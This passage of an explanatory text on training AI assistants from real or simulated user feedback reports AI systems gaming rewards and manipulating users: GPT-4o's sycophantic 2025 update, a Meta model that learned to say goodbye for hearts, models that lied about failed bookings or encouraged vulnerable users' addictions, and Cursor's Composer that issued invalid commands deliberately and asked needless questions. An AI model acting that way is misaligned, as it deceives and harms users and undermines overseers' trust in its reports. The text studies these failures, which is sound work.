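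GPT-4o's score as the assistant in coding and maths tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they did not run these tasks with people. UserLM-8b also conveyed about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements that were not in the task. Part of the drop may therefore have occurred because UserLM-8b described the tasks incompletely or inaccurately.

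The τ-bench study suggests that writing like a person in general conversation isn't enough to play a particular customer. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below most general-purpose models, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. Agents succeeded less often with it than with people, which the researchers attribute to its difficulty in following complicated instructions.

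### Training against simulated users

Testing with people is affordable. Dou and colleagues paid $20 an hour. At that rate, 495 ten-minute conversations would cost about $1,650. A training run of 100,000 would cost about $330,000, so training depends much more heavily on simulators.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether the gains from such training carry over to people. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a larger Qwen model prompted to play the role, and another was the same larger model fine-tuned on real users' messages. The reward was a score from 0 to 10, given to the assistant by two other language models that read each finished conversation.

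The table shows these scores multiplied by ten. The last row uses a simulator built from different conversations, which no assistant had encountered in training.

| Tested with | Before training | Trained with role-player | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

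This is cross-play with users as the partners instead of cooks. The assistant trained with the role-player gained 20 points when tested with it but only 12 with the others, whereas the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did well with all three.

In the human test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. They chose the better reply at each turn, for at least five turns, and the conversation continued from that reply. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the untrained one 50.6% of the time (95% interval 46.5 to 54.9), so its gain in simulation did not carry over to real people. They preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1% of the time (54.3 to 61.8).

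Even a test with a simulator not used in training had therefore overestimated the first assistant's performance. One reason may be that the test's two model judges had also supplied the reward in training, so the assistant could have learned to give responses that they score highly. In a benchmark with different judges, it beat the untrained version in only 55.4% of comparisons.

The human study included only the simplest role-player and covered only writing. In the benchmark, giving the role-player varied personalities closed about half the gap to the fine-tuned simulator, and people might have noticed an improvement too. Using a larger model as the role-player made no significant difference. The two training methods did not differ significantly on the benchmark's maths and coding tasks, perhaps because success there depends less on understanding the user. Suh and colleagues did not test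 agents with tools and rulebooks, such as those in τ-bench.

More recent projects have better simulators but weaker evidence about how agents perform with real people. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a simulator on human conversations and 13 kinds of realistic behaviour. Agents that practised with it beat agents that practised with GPT-5.5, a far more capable model, in tests with nine unfamiliar simulated users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used a model to score the assistants it trained. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) recruited 360 people but asked them to pick the real user's message from a pair, which tests the simulator rather than an agent trained with it.

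A simulator fine-tuned on real messages also imitates how people wrote to a particular assistant. The one that Suh and colleagues used for training was fine-tuned on conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Their second simulator, based on conversations with other assistants in another period, gave the same ranking, which is reassuring. But people may stop writing full sentences once they find that an assistant understands partial ones, and the simulator will not reflect that change. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant improves, which would require new conversations with people.

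## Chat assistants trained on the reactions of their users

A company with millions of users can train its assistant on their reactions instead of simulating them. Real users have real needs, and their reactions change as their habits do, while a simulator fitted to last year's conversations becomes outdated. The drawback is that any flaw in the reward or failed experiment affects people who only wanted an answer.

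### Release, record, reward, repeat

The company releases a policy and records how users react to it. They might press a thumbs-up button, accept a suggestion, or write back to complain. A program turns the reactions into rewards, training adjusts the policy, and the company releases the new version and starts again. If $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ the reply and $r$ the reward, training moves the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

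$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

which makes well-rewarded replies more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. Four things make this harder with people than in a simulator.

*Feedback is sparse and biased.* Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot give a heart to about 0.1% of its messages. In *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a bot trained on users' votes got no more votes than other bots, because people voted too rarely to provide a good signal. The users who do react may also differ from those who don't. As an invented example, suppose a plain reply pleases 80% of readers and a flattering one pleases 50%, but only 1 in 1,000 pleased readers gives the plain reply a heart, compared with 1 in 200 for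 the flattering one. Per 100,000 readers, the plain reply gets 80 hearts and the flattering one gets 250.

Other signals are more plentiful but harder to interpret. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) treats quitting a conversation as a sign of a poor reply, but calls this a coarse proxy. People also leave when they have what they wanted. Even a written complaint can be ambiguous. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message may call for several changes, each suited to different tasks, or give no reliable basis for any.

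*Users change in response to the system.* People who find that an assistant agrees with everything may stop asking it for criticism, which gives the company fewer chances to learn that the assistant's criticism is poor.

The policy explores on real people, so it can learn that a reply is bad only by giving it to one of them. Bad advice to someone in distress may do far more harm than a bad code suggestion, which wastes a second of a programmer's time.

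Each update makes earlier data less relevant, because the formula averages over replies from the current policy, while the stored replies came from an older one. Importance sampling, the weighting method from the tests of driverless cars, can correct for this only in short replies, because every word is a step and the method becomes unreliable over many steps. It also cannot correct for changes in the users.

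### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI updated the model every few months, using reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The April update combined changes to how the model used user feedback, memory and recent data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

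OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the combined model, including an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the behaviour felt slightly off; some worried about tone and style |
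| Dedicated test for sycophancy | None |

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a definition of sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on tests. The company had to make a decision, and it chose its favourable numbers over the experts' impressions.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone on Friday. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

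OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer with a widely read blog, criticised the first as "relatively thin" and welcomed the second as much more in-depth.

In the second report, OpenAI is also more cautious about the cause and calls its explanation an early assessment. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user ratings probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

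The update as a whole almost certainly caused the sycophancy, since the previous version was more balanced. The evidence that the thumbs ratings in particular caused it is weaker. OpenAI's first report mentions that the company was already using such ratings to shape its models, so the update only increased their role. To separate the causes, OpenAI could have trained a model for each of the eight combinations of the three named changes and measured sycophancy in all of them. Neither report includes such a comparison, or any figure for how sycophantic the model was before and after the update.

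The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward because its measures included thumbs ratings. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then score well when other users rate it. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on users' approval or on someone having anticipated a problem and written a test for it.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates.

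### What a reward for hearts did at Meta

Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, which OpenAI's reports lack. They trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight heart reactions from users received during training. A second network, trained on a million messages, predicted whether a reply would get a heart, and its prediction served as the reward for hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

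| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The model learned to say goodbye, and in some conversations the third version did so at every turn, even though the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and became more cheerful in tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

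The network predicted hearts well. Its scores had closely matched the heart rates of ten earlier models (a correlation of 0.95), and higher scores again brought more hearts. But hearts were no longer a reliable sign of helpfulness. More accurate predictions would not have fixed this, though the researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness.

The 28% increase has a 95% interval of about 19% to 37%. That interval assumes the prompts are independent, but the test assigned users rather than individual prompts, and each user may have sent many, so the real uncertainty is larger. The 10% increase for the second version was barely significant and might not remain so after a correction.

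Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. An increase of 10 percentage points in the rate at which a user gave hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying. But the rise from 100 to 128 hearts is only 0.028 percentage points, which at that ratio would raise the odds by about 0.02%. This estimate also assumes that giving hearts causes people to stay, but people who already like the assistant may do both.

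### Two users in a hundred

The flattery in the GPT-4o update was widespread enough to notice within days. It would have been harder to notice if the model had flattered only the people who reward flattery. Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce this selective behavior.

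The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. In each round, simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model on both.

In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip or a table, but the booking tool always failed and the user could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users with problems such as gambling or drinking asked for support. When all of them gave high ratings to responses that encouraged the habit, the model learned to encourage it.

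The team then made only 2% of the users in the support setting respond this way. Profiles described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. After training, the model encouraged the harmful habits of the gullible or dependent users but gave the others sound advice. The result held even when the profiles did not explicitly call anyone gullible.

Selecting the best-rated conversations for training may help explain how such a small group had so much influence. If the 2% of conversations with gullible users received the highest ratings, they could make up nearly a third of the top 6.25% used as positive examples. Real feedback could have a similar bias, since a small, enthusiastic group can give many of the heart reactions when few other users react.

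These invented figures show why average scores can hide the problem.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to the other 98% | 3% | 1% |
| Harmful replies to the gullible 2% | 3% | 90% |
| Harmful replies overall | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Positive ratings from the other 98% | 70% | 70% |
| Positive ratings from the gullible 2% | 60% | 95% |
| Positive ratings overall | 69.8% | 70.5% |

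Both averages improve, although the model has become dangerous for one user in fifty. A standard safety benchmark could give an even better result than the overall figure. If none of its prompts resembles a message from a gullible user, 1% of the model's replies to them will be harmful. In the experiment with 2% gullible users, the trained model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

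Two remedies disappointed the researchers. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the assistant then learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

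All the users in this study were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance that some would reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit such users, but it does not measure how common they are in real life. Williams and colleagues considered a trial with real people too costly and possibly unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real annotators about whether an answer was correct.

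In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested 15 models that were given a hidden goal instead of learning one from feedback. They gave the models 540 everyday decisions, such as whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, noted which option each model recommended, and then instructed it to promote the other. Twelve of the 15 used a customer's distress or money trouble as an argument for that option. Across nine open models, such arguments were 10.4 percentage points more common with customers who mentioned tight finances than with those who said money was no issue. The models did not similarly target customers who said they knew little about the subject. One model, GPT-6.1-sol, hardly ever followed the hidden goal.

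These models could recognise and use a vulnerability without any training on user ratings, so such training would not have to teach the skill from scratch. But the researchers supplied the customers' messages, and nobody had to act on the advice. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026) in which real people consulted advisers with a hidden objective. The participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

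### Learning from what people write back

Unlike a heart or thumb reaction, a written reply can explain what was wrong. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied more than a million logged conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of their messages, users tried again and included some feedback, such as a request for more detail. Only 1.25% of messages expressed satisfaction.

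The Meta-led team used the complaints to train a small Llama model. They had the model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer in light of the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. They also gave it a summary of that user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations. Ten people compared the trained model's answers with the original model's and preferred the trained model's 73% of the time.

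Users' complaints account for only part of the improvement. With another model as judge, the original model's answers beat ChatGPT's 32.5% of the time, and the trained model's 52.0%. A version that rewrote its answers without seeing the complaints reached 46.3%, so about 70% of the improvement did not require them. Without a reward model to filter out poor rewrites, the gain was only 2.5 points, because real messages include bad advice and requests that contradict earlier ones.

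To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, Jin and colleagues replaced them with answers from Llama but kept the users' messages. A complaint could therefore refer to a fault that the new answer did not have. Log replay has a similar problem, because recorded drivers react to a car that is no longer there. Jin and colleagues expect larger gains from a model that keeps learning from its own conversations, but they did not test one. They also expect people to give more feedback once they know that a model learns from it.

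*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) does without the rewrite. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and objects. The method takes each word of the model's own answer and compares $p$, the probability that the model gave it at first, with $q$, the probability that it gives the same word once it has seen the objection. The word's value is

$$\log\frac{q}{p}.$$

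The superfluous words become less likely, so their values are negative and training discourages them in particular. This works only if the model interprets the user's objection correctly. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) also stresses that a system must interpret an implicit reaction before learning from it.

### Cursor's coding models

Programming offers quicker and clearer feedback. Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains the Tab model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The model handles over 400 million requests a day.

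The reward has to teach the model when to stay quiet as well as what to suggest. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so it is worth showing only when $p$ is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's length and of edits elsewhere in the code.

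Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the model and collect data for the next one, which keeps the data close to the current policy. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$), and most of the benefit was fewer interruptions. If programmers had, hypothetically, accepted 30% of the old suggestions, rejections would have fallen by about 30%.

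Even this signal is imperfect. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the idea in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer does not accept it within ten seconds. The model is therefore trained to treat a suggestion as wrong even if the programmer was still reading it or had stepped away.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files and runs commands as well as editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release an improved version every five hours, after checking it against a set of coding tests. They prefer real users to simulated ones because people are much harder to simulate than computers. In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell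 by 10.3%.

The company reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. Faster responses may also have pleased users regardless of code quality. Cursor has released more models since Composer 1.5, including Composer 2.5, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes.

Composer found ways to exploit its reward, as the traffic controllers did when they crashed to stop losing points. At first, the engineers discarded every example in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when a task looked too hard. If success earns 1 point and failure loses 1 (again, invented figures), attempting a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 points on average, while a discarded example earns 0. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

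Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage unnecessary ones. The model's rate of editing would have fallen sharply if the engineers had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder, because cheating that scores well in a simulator is less likely to satisfy users with work to do. They add that a higher score means a better model if the reward measures what users want. But both exploits raised the score because the reward did not measure that. Such failures are easier to find in coding, since a programmer can run the code and the company can count how many edits remain in it. A model that gets most of its feedback within an hour would still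 not learn from a security flaw that surfaces six months later.

### Recommenders that change what people like

Companies trained recommender systems on users' behaviour long before they trained chat assistants that way. A recommender can get more clicks by learning what people like or by changing it, and both look the same in the data.

Suppose a news app shows someone 100 articles a week. If the articles are varied, the person clicks on 20 of them. If they are all one kind of story, the person clicks on only 10 a week at first, but after two weeks their taste has narrowed and they click on 30. A system that maximises this week's clicks shows varied articles. Over ten weeks, however, varied articles get 200 clicks and one kind of story gets $2\times10+8\times30=260$, so a system that maximises clicks over that period narrows the reader's taste. If the company then asks how relevant the articles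 are, the reader may well give a higher score than before.

Williams and colleagues cite work by Carroll and colleagues (2022) and by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) as evidence that recommender systems trained on feedback have incentives to influence people in harmful ways. An incentive does not show how much any real platform has changed its users. To measure that, a platform could randomly give some people a varied selection for several months, then show everyone the same mixture and compare what they choose. Even a clear difference would not settle whether the change was harmful, because people also come to enjoy things they are later glad to have discovered. Whoever evaluates the system has to decide whether to score it by a person's earlier preferences or their later ones.

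After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which should discourage flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. But a longer view also increases the reward for changing the user, as in the news example. When Williams and colleagues trained models over up to ten conversational steps, harmful behaviour did not increase much compared with one or two steps. They suspect that their training method was too unstable over long conversations, and they expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. Long-term measures are also harder to use. Han and colleagues found that user retention, for example, is difficult to predict from individual replies.

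### What A/B tests and staged releases can catch

An A/B test has a control group, which the traffic experiment in Tennessee lacked. Unlike a simulator or laboratory study, it combines that control group with the assistant's intended users, who are using it as they normally do.

However, the test shows only how a version performs on the chosen measure. Meta's trial reliably showed that its model earned more hearts, and anyone who looked only at hearts would have released the version that kept saying goodbye. It is therefore safer to judge a new version partly by something that training did not reward, such as whether people later regretted following its advice.

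A week-long test is also limited because it records first impressions, before people have come to rely on the assistant or learned to distrust it. A company could keep a random group of users on the old version for several months, as Loon kept some balloons under its old controller. Frequent updates make this harder because the new version will change many times before the comparison ends. At Cursor, for example, the comparison would then assess the whole training process rather than any single version.

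In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a few users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the number of people harmed, but only if the company watches for the right problem and waits long enough to see it. GPT-4o's full release took two days, and the problem became clear two days later.

Small groups are difficult to protect even with a careful design. A first stage with 10,000 users would include about 200 from a vulnerable group that makes up 2% of users. If each has one conversation and the rate of harmful replies doubles from 3% to 6%, the expected number rises from 6 to 12, which could easily happen by chance. The company would also have to know which users belong to the group. OpenAI's alpha phase may not reach them, because it relies on people who volunteer to give feedback, and someone who turns to a chatbot in a crisis is probably less likely to sign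 up.
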